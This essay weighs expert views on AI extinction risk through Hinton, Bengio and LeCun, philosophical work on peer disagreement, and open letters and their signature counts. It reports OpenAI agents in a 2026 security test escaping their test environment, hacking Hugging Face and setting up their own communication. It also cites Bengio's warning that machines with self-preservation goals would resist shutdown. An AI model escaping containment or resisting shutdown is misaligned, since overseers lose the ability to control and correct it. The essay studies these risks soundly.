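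Their objection also doesn't support a low estimate. They remark, correctly, that governments don't worry much about alien invasions, which are likewise speculative. People who ignore alien invasions have judged the probability to be tiny, rather than declined to estimate it. They made that judgment without a record of past invasions, because there is no sign of any aliens on the way. But companies are openly trying to build the AI systems in question. That doesn't show that the systems will be dangerous, but anyone who wants to treat the risk as negligible, or as large, needs an argument beyond the fact that the probability is unknown.

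Policymakers can take the forecasts into account without treating them as measurements. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, accepts that experts' subjective judgements may be the best evidence available, but recommends that policymakers also use other tools for handling uncertainty. The forecasts have also helped show why people disagree. The sceptics gave powerful AI by 2100 a 90% chance, so the disagreement was not simply a matter of their expecting less from AI.

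## Hinton, Bengio and LeCun: prize-winners who disagree

Forecasters have no track record of predicting extinction, so many people ask what the most distinguished AI scientists think. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could wipe out humanity, while LeCun rejects the idea.

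### What each of them thinks

Hinton, who also won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, worries mainly because he expects AI to become much more intelligent than people, an expectation he called "my guess" on stage in 2026, according to Fortune (2026). On 9 September 2026, an interviewer on the BBC programme Newsnight asked him whether there was more than a 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) quotes his answer that "nobody knows how to estimate it", but that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that a senior researcher at the AI company Anthropic had just put the odds above 10%. Hinton was declining to reject a number the interviewer had supplied, which is weaker evidence than an estimate he had reached himself.

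He has also given similar numbers for different events. In April 2025 he gave 10–20% for AI eventually taking control from humans, as CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* reported. In September 2026 he gave the same range for "catastrophic harm" and called it more of a gut feeling than a scientific estimate, according to NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*. If extinction within ten years had a 10% chance, the 10–20% for AI ever taking control would leave at most 10 percentage points for takeovers that happen later or that people survive. But Hinton doesn't seem to intend such precision. In an October 2026 interview that Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* describes, he said that the point of giving numbers is to convey that the risk is serious, since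 nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, replied, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific" (Geo News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning*, 2026). He is right about the number, and Hinton more or less agrees. But Huang's own claim that there is a 0% chance of AI destroying the world by 2030 has no better scientific basis, and he has a financial interest because Nvidia sells AI chips. Hinton also overreaches when he says, in the same BBC interview, that it is "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1% (NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* also covers the interview). If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can show that it is above 1%. Hinton could still say that nobody has good enough grounds to be 99% sure of safety, and people can assess that claim without knowing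 who made it.

Bengio worries about the goals that very intelligent machines would have. In May 2026, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported his warning that machines with their own "preservation goals" could cause human extinction within ten years. A machine with the goal of continuing to exist has a reason to resist people who might switch it off.

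LeCun told Forlini that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). His main reason is that the drive to dominate comes from biology, not intelligence, so a machine could be very clever without wanting power (*Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, on a French developers' site). He also thinks language models lack real understanding. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he called an AI takeover science fiction, arguing that AI improves gradually in many separate areas, so a superhuman system can't suddenly appear and rule over people (박, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, 2026).

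The two sides even disagree about events that have already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test got out of their test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Hinton called the agents' ability to break into accounts and set up their own means of communication "a stark warning". LeCun told Forlini that the agents were doing exactly what people had asked, and that the environments meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed".

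Both descriptions could be accurate. Stuart Russell argues that the danger comes from systems that follow their instructions too literally. LeCun also calls such incidents "totally preventable", but that is only partly reassuring when a company could have prevented an accident and didn't.

### What their expertise covers

Judging the risk of extinction from AI requires knowing how neural networks learn, what future systems will be able to do, and how companies and governments will respond. A Turing Award for deep learning is strong evidence only of the first kind of knowledge.

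Few people have a better record on how neural networks learn than Hinton, Bengio and LeCun. Hinton recalls in WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025) that when he started, most AI researchers thought it was nonsense that a network with random connection strengths could learn anything complicated. The three persisted for decades and turned out to be right. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a 2023 forum essay, credits them for this but adds that they chose neural networks because they resemble the brain, which is probably not why the networks work so well. It also points out that the people who build the latest models know more about the details than the three do.

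Their records in predicting what AI systems will be able to do are much less impressive. In 2016 Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still train and employ them. In 2022 LeCun said on a podcast that a model trained only on text, even a future "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By the following year chatbots were correctly answering questions about situations like this, though LeCun might say they still didn't understand the questions. Hinton expected too much of AI and LeCun too little, so each erred in the direction of his current view on the danger. Bengio erred in the opposite direction from his current view, because he used to believe that human-level AI was far off.

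Hinton has made some forecasts that people will be able to check. He expects AI to surpass the world's best mathematicians within a decade, Fortune reports. He also expects an AI accident comparable to Chernobyl in late 2026 or in 2027, such as an attack that causes a massive power cut or paralyses the financial system for a week, according to Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”*. If no such accident happens by the end of 2027, that should count against his judgement about near-term dangers. If one does happen, he will deserve credit for the forecast, although an attack on a power grid would be far less severe than extinction.

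None of the three has a comparable record on how society responds to technology, though they often talk about it. Hinton said in September 2025 that AI would cause massive unemployment and a huge rise in profits (Fortune, 2025). LeCun says that economists, not company heads, should judge the effect on jobs, but in the same interview he calls the idea that AI will eliminate 20% of jobs absurdly stupid (TVN24, *Nie zniszczy świata ani rynku pracy". Ekspert uspokaja*). In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) complains that the media too rarely separate what a witness is in a position to know from what lies outside their expertise. He was writing about a former Anthropic employee, but the complaint applies just as well to prize-winners.

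Much of the disagreement between the three lies outside the work that won them the prize. LeCun told his audience in Seoul that AI development with proper safety standards is safer than building jet aircraft. That depends on whether companies and governments will adopt such standards in time, which a deep-learning researcher is no better placed to know than a historian of aviation. Whether a very capable system would seek power is closer to their field, because training shapes what systems do, but nobody has trained a system of the kind they disagree about. Their careers are also closely connected. LeCun joined Hinton's research group after his doctorate, and Bengio later worked with LeCun at Bell Labs. They reach opposite conclusions despite such similar backgrounds, so their expertise evidently doesn't settle the question.

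Citing Hinton and Bengio without mentioning LeCun is therefore misleading. In the example from the first section, two independent alarms raised a 2% estimate to about 16%, and adding one silent expert would lower it to about 8%. LeCun has publicly disagreed, which should probably lower the estimate further than silence would.

### How much a change of mind adds

In 2023 Hinton and Bengio both became much more worried. Hinton left Google that year so that he could speak freely about the risks. A commenter on the 2023 essay cites an interview in which Hinton explains why he became concerned. While working on a learning method inspired by the brain, he realised that backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, was going to work better than anything modelled on the brain. Bengio changed his mind after seeing ChatGPT and GPT-4.

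Reversals like these can be stronger evidence than a lifelong view, because some people would hold their view whatever the evidence showed. Suppose 30% of experts worry about any powerful technology, and the other 70% follow the evidence, which leads half of them to worry if the danger is real and a tenth of them if it is not. If we know nothing else about an expert, that expert is only about 1.8 times as likely to worry if the danger is real as if it is not (0.65/0.37). But an expert who was unworried for decades can't be one of the 30%, so that expert is five times as likely to worry if the danger is real (0.5/0.1).

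Hinton's reversal was also unwelcome to him in some ways, because it is unpleasant to conclude that your life's work may be a disaster. iefimerida's *Ίσως τελικά η ανθρωπότητα να ήταν καλύτερα χωρίς την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* reports him saying that his reputation makes him a spokesman and that he must risk all of it on this. This is good evidence that he is sincere, but sincere people are often wrong.

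The two reversals should count as less than two independent pieces of evidence. Hinton and Bengio are old colleagues who changed their minds within months of each other while watching the same technology improve. There are also thousands of AI researchers, so some would change their minds in each direction even if the evidence stayed the same. A famous scientist who becomes alarmed is more likely to make the news than one who gradually becomes less worried. One would need to know how many experts moved the other way to judge what the reversals show.

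Much of what Hinton and Bengio learned in 2023 concerned how capable AI could become, and how soon. Hinton's timeline went from 30–50 years to 10–20, and then to perhaps ten or less, according to Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026). Someone who thinks AI will never be that capable should take this seriously. But it does little to weaken LeCun's argument that even a very capable machine wouldn't want to dominate anyone. He isn't necessarily being stubborn in keeping this view, because it never depended on long timelines.

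Paul Christiano's change of view in September 2026 was less dramatic. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Christiano, who had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and be made safe, now sees a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He had co-written an influential paper on AI safety in 2016, so he was already concerned and became more so. The 30% in the example could include people like him, so his change is weaker evidence than Hinton's. It is still some evidence, because he had specific reasons for expecting gradual progress and has given up at least some of them.

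### What equals should do when they disagree

Philosophers have studied what people should believe when someone equally well informed and equally good at reasoning disagrees with them. David Christensen gives an example in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). You and some friends divide a restaurant bill in your heads. You get $43 each, and a friend who is as good at arithmetic as you are gets $45. Christensen says you should become much less confident in $43 and consider $45 about equally likely. Philosophers call this a conciliatory view.

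In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga argues that before hearing another person's answer, you should estimate how likely you would be to be right if the two of you disagreed. If you consider the other person your equal, the estimate is one half, and you should keep it after you discover the disagreement. You can't decide that you are more reliable simply because the other person's answer looks wrong to you. On this view, Hinton should worry less because LeCun disagrees with him, and LeCun should worry more because Hinton and Bengio disagree with him.

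Thomas Kelly gives the steadfast answer in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005). If two people have the same evidence and one of them has reasoned correctly, that person doesn't have to change their view because the other made a mistake. If LeCun is right that intelligence brings no desire for power, Kelly's view allows him to keep that belief even though Hinton and Bengio, old friends who shared the prize with him, disagree. In later work Kelly gave the opinions of equals some weight, but alongside the original evidence, so the person who reasoned better may still revise their view less.

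Both answers have problems here. In the restaurant, the diners can all check the bill, and they know each other's record at arithmetic. LeCun and Hinton, however, disagree about whether language models understand anything, whether the July hack was a warning, and what motivates people who work on AI safety. LeCun told Forlini that such people usually have an agenda, and that followers of effective altruism in AI labs suffer from "paranoia". Elga accepts that when a dispute is connected to many others, as with abortion, the two sides may not regard each other as equals, since each thinks the other is wrong about nearly all the related questions. This is realistic, but it excuses people from compromise in the disputes where compromise might be most useful.

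On the steadfast view, whoever reasoned correctly should stand firm. That may suit the experts, but it is almost no help to an onlooker who doesn't know which of them reasoned correctly. Someone who can't judge the arguments well is therefore left with something like the conciliatory answer, and should not fully adopt either Hinton's fear or LeCun's confidence.

### Private estimates and averaged ones

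Hinton himself seems to follow the conciliatory view. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, that Hinton has said his independent assessment of the chance of AI killing everyone is above 50%. He has explained that he gives 10–20% in public because other people disagree. If those people average 5%, a public figure of 15%, the midpoint of his range, gives his own 50% a weight of about 22%, roughly as if he were one of four or five equals.

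But modesty can cause double counting when other people don't know about it. Suppose three people privately put the risk at 60%, 10% and 2%. The average is 24%. If the first person reports this average as their estimate, and the second then averages it with their own 10% and the third person's 2%, the second person gets 12%. The third person's low estimate has now influenced the result twice. The table continues the process. Each person in turn averages their private view with the latest figures from the other two, and the last two columns show what they report:

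| Private view | Reported if the 60% person goes first and the 2% person last | Reported if the 2% person goes first and the 60% person last |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 24% | 38% |
| 10% | 12% | 31% |
| 2% | 13% | 24% |
| **Average: 24%** | **16%** | **31%** |

An outsider who averages the three reports gets 16% or 31% depending on who spoke first, even though nobody has lied or learned anything about AI. Someone who averages Hinton's public 10–20% with LeCun's dismissal makes the same mistake, because Hinton has already lowered his number to allow for people like LeCun. Experts could help by giving two figures, one for their own assessment and one that takes account of everyone else's.

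The result also depends on the method of averaging. Another common method, which multiplies the three odds together and takes the cube root, turns the same private views into 13% instead of 24%. The instruction to weight peers equally doesn't determine which result is right.

### Garfinkel on deferring to Yudkowsky

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI risk, argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky just because he may well have thought about the danger longest. By then Yudkowsky was publicly treating extinction from misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers didn't intend) as almost certain. Garfinkel thought people should read Yudkowsky's arguments but give his estimates no more weight than those of other smart people who had studied the subject for a long time.

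Garfinkel's case rests on Yudkowsky's earlier predictions. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default. In 2001, he thought his small team could build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he expected that a few insights would let a small group with little computing power build an AI that would rapidly rewrite itself and become far more capable. AI progress has since depended on huge amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel also thinks Yudkowsky treated early arguments for AI risk as close to decisive even though they had important gaps.

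Garfinkel says that he cherry-picked these examples and that a full review would make Yudkowsky look better. He justifies the selection by saying that Yudkowsky already has many admirers and often draws attention to his own successes. Selected failures can refute the claim that someone has always been right about technology, but they can't show how often he is right. The nanotechnology prediction is still relevant despite Yudkowsky's age at the time, because it was so similar to his later one. In both, he predicted that a new technology would almost certainly cause extinction soon.

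The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected in the comments that people who break new ground will always have mixed records, and that many of their critics have clean ones only because they never made a big claim. He also argued that judging people by their calibration favours those who report an average of everyone's views over those who report what they privately think. If everyone then defers to the cautious averagers, they are deferring to people who are themselves deferring to others, as in the table above, and the original thinkers lose influence.

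Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but preferred to correct for that and still listen to him. In one of his examples, Yudkowsky is 90% sure of some key claims and Ngo is 10% sure. Ngo halves the 90% to 45% for overconfidence, then gives that figure a weight of 30% and his own a weight of 70%. The result is 20.5%, about twice what he would get by ignoring Yudkowsky. He thought that a factor of two hardly matters for many decisions, and that it is more important to learn which considerations an original thinker has noticed.

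Another commenter replied that the numbers can matter enormously. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing a pandemic that would end humanity makes a lasting difference in only one future in 10,000. If the chance is 50%, it makes a difference in half of them, so the work is 5,000 times more valuable. Garfinkel answered Ngo by distinguishing an unusually innovative thinker from someone whose probabilities deserve unusual weight. This distinction is sound and also applies to Hinton. His decades of original work are a good reason to hear him out on what could go wrong, but they give little support to any particular percentage.

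Some critics also wanted people to assess Yudkowsky's arguments directly rather than consider his past predictions. Garfinkel doesn't think people have to choose, since non-experts form their views both by weighing arguments and by deferring to others. This seems right, because most readers will miss some flaws in a technical argument. But a bad record doesn't refute an argument. If a reader finds no flaw in one of Yudkowsky's arguments, his mistake about nanotechnology is a reason to check it again, and perhaps to ask someone better qualified to check it.

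### Disagreement in an immature field

Yudkowsky and Soares instead think the split among the prize-winners shows that AI is an immature field, where nobody understands very well how the machines work. They say that roughly all the Manhattan Project scientists would have agreed that a global thermonuclear war carried a substantial risk of catastrophe. Experts in a mature field don't normally disagree so deeply about a machine they are building.

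People usually can't build a dangerous machine until they understand it, so a scientific field's immaturity is reassuring. Physicists still arguing about the basic properties of matter were nowhere near making an atomic bomb. But Yudkowsky and Soares point out that AI companies train their systems instead of designing them part by part, so the systems can become powerful before anyone understands them. They compare this to physicists growing larger and larger bombs without knowing how the bombs work, while a third of the leading experts dismiss the others' fears.

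The point about training is good, but the comparison with the Manhattan Project is less fair. People can easily agree that thermonuclear war would be dangerous, because the weapons are made to destroy cities. Whether a future AI would turn against people is much harder to judge, and experts could disagree about it even if they understood today's systems perfectly.

The field's immaturity also counts against confidence in disaster. If nobody understands these systems well enough to be sure they are safe, it is hard to see how Yudkowsky can be almost sure that their successors will kill everyone. He could answer that people who don't understand a powerful machine will almost certainly fail to control it. That may be true, but the experts' disagreement is evidence only that they don't understand the machine.

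## Open letters and signed statements on AI risk

Citing Hinton on one side and LeCun on the other gives a reader only a handful of famous names. Organisers of open letters try to show broader concern by collecting hundreds or thousands of signatures on a single text. Three are especially well known: a March 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI training, a one-sentence statement on extinction from May 2023, and an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. The signers endorsed different things, so the three can't all be cited as lists of people who think AI could kill everyone.

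### What the signers endorsed

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, in 2023. The letter asks all AI labs to stop "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asks governments to impose a moratorium if the labs don't stop quickly. It also calls for shared safety protocols, new regulators, watermarks on AI-generated material, legal liability for harm, and public money for safety research. The letter never mentions extinction. It comes closest when it asks whether people should develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", or risk losing control of civilisation. Its early signers included Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

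The *Statement on AI Risk* from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does research and advocacy, is a single sentence of 22 words. It holds that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", as it should be for other large-scale dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center classes 29 of the first 50 people on its list as AI scientists and the other 21 as "other notable figures", including Bill Gates and a US congressman. Signers endorse a view about priorities, but no particular policy. The statement gives no probability or date for extinction and does not explain how AI would cause it.

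The Future of Life Institute launched the superintelligence statement on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and there is also "strong public buy-in". Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed again, this time with Prince Harry, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

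These signers support the same proposal for different reasons. In the institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls superintelligent machines immoral and unnecessary as well as dangerous, and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complains about AI that grooms children and serves adverts. The signers also disagree about whether the proposal is a ban. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, says in the release that experts want to ban superintelligence, while Russell says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

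| | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Superintelligence statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What signers endorse | A six-month pause and a list of regulations | Treating extinction risk from AI as a global priority | A prohibition until two conditions hold |
| Names at launch | About 1,100 | More than 350 | More than 1,000, and over 15,000 by the end of the first day |
| Later count | 31,810 | Hundreds | 134,015 |

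The launch figures for the first two texts come from Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* and Goudarzi (2023). For the third text, The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* gives the early signers, and the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* gives the first-day total.

### What the organisers checked

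The Future of Life Institute personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures before it published the pause letter, then let anyone sign online. Someone shared the letter before its release date, and pranksters added false names. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, these included Yann LeCun and Xi Jinping. The institute now says it confirms signatures by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review them. It marks a signature as verified only if it has contacted the person directly or found a public declaration that they signed.

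The Center for AI Safety had a much shorter list to check, and it confirmed every signer by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). By contrast, people could sign the superintelligence statement through Eko, a separate campaigning site. In a forum post, *Statement on Superintelligence*, plex (2025) guessed that Eko checked names less strictly and that its signatures counted toward the total.

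A few false names are embarrassing but hardly change a count of 30,000. It matters more who the genuine signers are. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) reports signatures from over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors. Running a company or holding a professorship in an unrelated subject does not in itself qualify someone to judge the risk from AI.

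A verified signature also doesn't show that the signer believes the text. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 early signers of the pause letter, heard back from 37, and interviewed 21 of those. Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and another signer had not read the whole letter. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter warn about. But James Koppel, who also signed, thought that nobody should develop powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity.

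The pause letter signers who replied had signed mainly to draw attention. Some wanted regulators to act, and others hoped the letter would give companies an excuse to be more careful. All of them thought AI development was moving too fast. Their answers show that signing the letter is poor evidence that someone fears extinction. The paper can't show what share of all signers did fear it, because it was coursework that wasn't peer-reviewed and the quarter who replied may not be typical.

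### Why a short text attracts signers

Each claim in a text gives some people a reason not to sign. If 90% of the people approached accept each claim, and their objections are unrelated, 90% will accept a text with one claim but only about 35% will accept all the claims in a text with ten. Many people, including Vardi, sign without accepting every claim, so their signatures are weak evidence that they agree with any particular one.

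Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, kept the extinction statement short because, he says in a report carried by techyes, a menu of 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message. An organiser of an unrelated petition made a similar point in the comments on *Statement on AI Extinction*, recalling that cautious wording had brought in more high-profile signers. The wording of the extinction statement allowed the heads of the leading AI companies to sign it. They had not signed the pause letter, which called for a pause that would have interrupted their own work.

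The pause letter is longer than the extinction statement but has far more names, because its organisers opened it to the public, while the Center for AI Safety sought notable signatories. A short text makes each person approached more likely to sign, which is how the center got the heads of rival companies and their academic critics to sign the same sentence.

But it also means that people with very different beliefs can sign. Someone who expects machines to kill everyone by 2030 could endorse the sentence, and so could someone who sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that terrorists will use AI to create a deadly virus this century. Most readers would assume that a signer at least believes AI poses some risk of extinction, but the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, after signing, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He had taken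 the statement to mean that AI was a risk like pandemics and nuclear war, worth taking seriously but not panicking about.

Nobody knows how many other signers read it that way. Hinton and Bengio clearly meant the word "extinction", since they have said so elsewhere. For less outspoken signers, signing shows that they want more attention paid to severe risks from AI. It doesn't show whether they would put the chance of extinction at 0.1% or 50%, so the signers' views can't be averaged into a probability.

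### Objections and refusals

Some of the strongest criticism of the pause letter came from researchers whose work it cited. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had published "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a critique of large language models. The letter's first footnote lists the paper among the research showing that AI can pose profound risks to society and humanity. The four objected in a statement from DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded. They argued that the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what AI systems could do and distracted people from harm that companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers, mass theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws that force companies to disclose their training data and model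 designs, and a say for the people most affected by AI.

They went too far in claiming that the letter addressed none of these harms. It asks whether we should let machines flood information channels with propaganda, and the four welcomed its proposal for watermarks. The Future of Life Institute replied that present harms concern it deeply, that it had supported laws against some of them, and that people can work on both problems. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell also complained that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". The institute suggested a limit on the computing power used in training.

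The argument about distraction concerns what people should pay attention to, so it could be right even if the danger is real. But the four critics also called the digital minds imaginary, which disputes the danger itself. A list of signatures doesn't record such disagreement. The letter had also cited the critics' paper, in effect using them as supporting evidence.

The extinction statement drew different objections. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued that people using AI recklessly or maliciously would become dangerous long before any machine acted on its own. They also warned that the regulation AI company heads were proposing would strengthen those companies. Their main objection was to the words "global priority". They argued that if the signers thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone,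 the company heads among them should shut down their data centres at once, and that if the danger was further off, the harm AI was already doing should come first.

That objection does not account for a point from the 2014–2016 dispute, that a distant danger may need early preparation. It is stronger against the company heads, whose conduct is hard to reconcile with the fear they profess. It also shows a limit of the signers' expertise, since computer scientists are not specially qualified to judge how the danger of AI compares with that of nuclear war.

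In response to the charge of neglecting present harms, Hendrycks said that societies can manage several risks at once. In its press release, the center called it crucial to deal with the harm people are already feeling. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that members of the public who disagreed with the statement most often said that other priorities, especially climate change, were more important.

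Andrew Ng and Meta's leaders did not sign. Ng explained in his newsletter *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* (2023) that he respected many of the signers but wanted a conversation about realistic risks. In the comments on the launch announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, one reader reported that the most common objection on a technology forum was that AI companies wanted regulation to keep out competitors. Others answered that most signers were academics, who would gain nothing from this. Someone replied that professors might also prefer to warn about a distant danger because that is easier than changing research that contributes to present ones.

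Some people were missing for reasons unrelated to the merits of the statement. Musk had warned about extinction for years but did not sign, and readers guessed that the organisers had not asked him because he was controversial. Lazar and his co-authors agreed that possible extreme risks from future AI should be part of the discussion. It would therefore be wrong to assume that everyone who did not sign was unworried.

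### The missing denominator

The extinction statement, like Alexander's 2015 list of quotations, refutes the claim that no serious expert is worried. It does so more clearly because the signers agreed to its exact wording and can't say they were quoted out of context.

The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's statement says that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement should create "common knowledge" of how many experts share that concern. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does too. Hendrycks said that many researchers were worried in private but that even people in AI believed there were only a handful of "doomers". If so, a public list could make it easier for other worried researchers to speak. It would also make later expressions of concern less independent, since people who sign after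 seeing Hinton's name may be partly following him.

The list can't show what share of experts are worried. Suppose there are N qualified people, a share s of them hold the view, and a fraction q of those who hold it are asked and agree to sign. If nobody signs without holding the view, then

number of signers = N × s × q

The organisers of an open letter report how many people signed it, but readers want to know what share of researchers are worried. That share could be almost anything unless someone knows what fraction of worried researchers signed. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers for its 2023 survey. Suppose that 200 of them signed the extinction statement. Then 1% of the 20,000 were worried if every worried researcher signed, and half were worried if only one in 50 of the worried researchers did. The survey has its own weaknesses, but its readers know how many people the team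 invited.

The center's press release mentions three Turing Award winners among the signers, but more than 70 people had won the award by 2023. The others were not necessarily unconcerned, since some had died, many had never worked on AI, and the center may not have approached them. The three signatures therefore don't show what Turing Award winners in general think.

Few open letters collect signatures for the opposite view, since people who see no emergency have little reason to write one. One exception is a letter published in July 2023 by BCS, a British professional body for computing, which called AI a force for good and not an existential threat. It had more than 1,300 signatures, over three times as many as the extinction statement had at launch. These counts can't be used to estimate the share of experts who are worried, because the two organisations approached different people with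 different texts, and neither list includes the number of people asked to sign.

### The Oregon Petition and Project Steve

Disputes about climate change and evolution show that a raw count of signatures can be very misleading. In 1998 a small private institute in Oregon began circulating a petition that urged the US government to reject the Kyoto agreement on greenhouse gases. The petition claimed there was no convincing evidence that these gases would cause catastrophic heating. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, wrote a covering letter, and about 31,000 people with scientific or technical degrees eventually signed the petition.

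The Oregon Petition, which says there is no convincing evidence that human greenhouse gas emissions will cause catastrophic warming, has almost exactly as many signatures as the pause letter. But a bachelor's degree in a relevant subject was enough to qualify, and American universities had awarded roughly ten million of those since 1970. The signers were therefore about 0.3% of those eligible, and the organisers classified only 39 of them as climatologists. Direct studies of climate scientists' views find overwhelming agreement that humans are causing global warming.

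The 31,000-signature petition against climate science doesn't show that the AI statements are wrong. A much higher proportion of the extinction statement's signers are relevant specialists, including some of the most cited people in the field. But anyone who dismisses the petition because most of its signers weren't experts can't consistently treat the 134,015 signatures against superintelligence as expert evidence. Most of those signatures come from members of the public and show popular demand for caution. Listing the few hundred AI researchers among the signers separately would be more informative.

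Project Steve makes a similar point as a joke. Opponents of evolution had published lists of scientists who doubted Darwin, and the best known eventually reached about 1,000 names. In 2003 the National Center for Science Education, which defends the teaching of evolution in American schools, responded with a statement supporting evolution that only scientists named Steve, or a variant such as Stephanie or Esteban, could sign. More than 1,400 have signed it.

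About 1% of Americans have a name like Steve. If the doubters' list of 1,000 scientists is typical, it contains about ten Steves, so supporters of evolution outnumber doubters among Steves by about 140 to 1. The comparison works because a person's first name has nothing to do with their opinion of evolution. The supporters' list is longer than the doubters' even though it draws on only about 1% of the profession, which shows that 1,000 scientists are a small share of the whole.

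Even this comparison has no true denominator, because nobody knows how many Steves ignored the project or how hard each side looked for signers. But a gap of 140 to 1 is large enough to be informative despite a lot of uncertainty about both. AI researchers are much more evenly divided, so small differences in recruitment could decide which list was longer, even if both lists were restricted to Steves.

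Organisers who approach people individually could fix much of the problem by publishing how many they approached and how many declined. The extinction statement's 350 names would be much stronger evidence of widespread concern if the center had asked 400 people than if it had asked 5,000.

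## Warnings from employees and heads of AI companies

Employees of the leading AI companies work with models that nobody outside has seen, so their warnings might contain new information. Most other people who sign open letters about AI know only what is public. Many of these employees also own shares in the companies they warn about, which makes critics suspicious.

### The warnings of 2024 and 2026

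On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They listed dangers ranging from entrenched inequality to a loss of control that could end in human extinction. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with regulators, and not to punish people who go public when other channels have failed. They did not ask anyone to slow down. Six of the thirteen withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

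Two years later, speaking up had become much more common. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of the leading companies, had 1,134 signers on 28 July. The number later reached 1,386. The signers include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They see a real risk that if AI automates AI research, it will improve faster than people can understand or control it. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing such research. They do not ask for a slowdown itself, although some newspapers described the statement that way.

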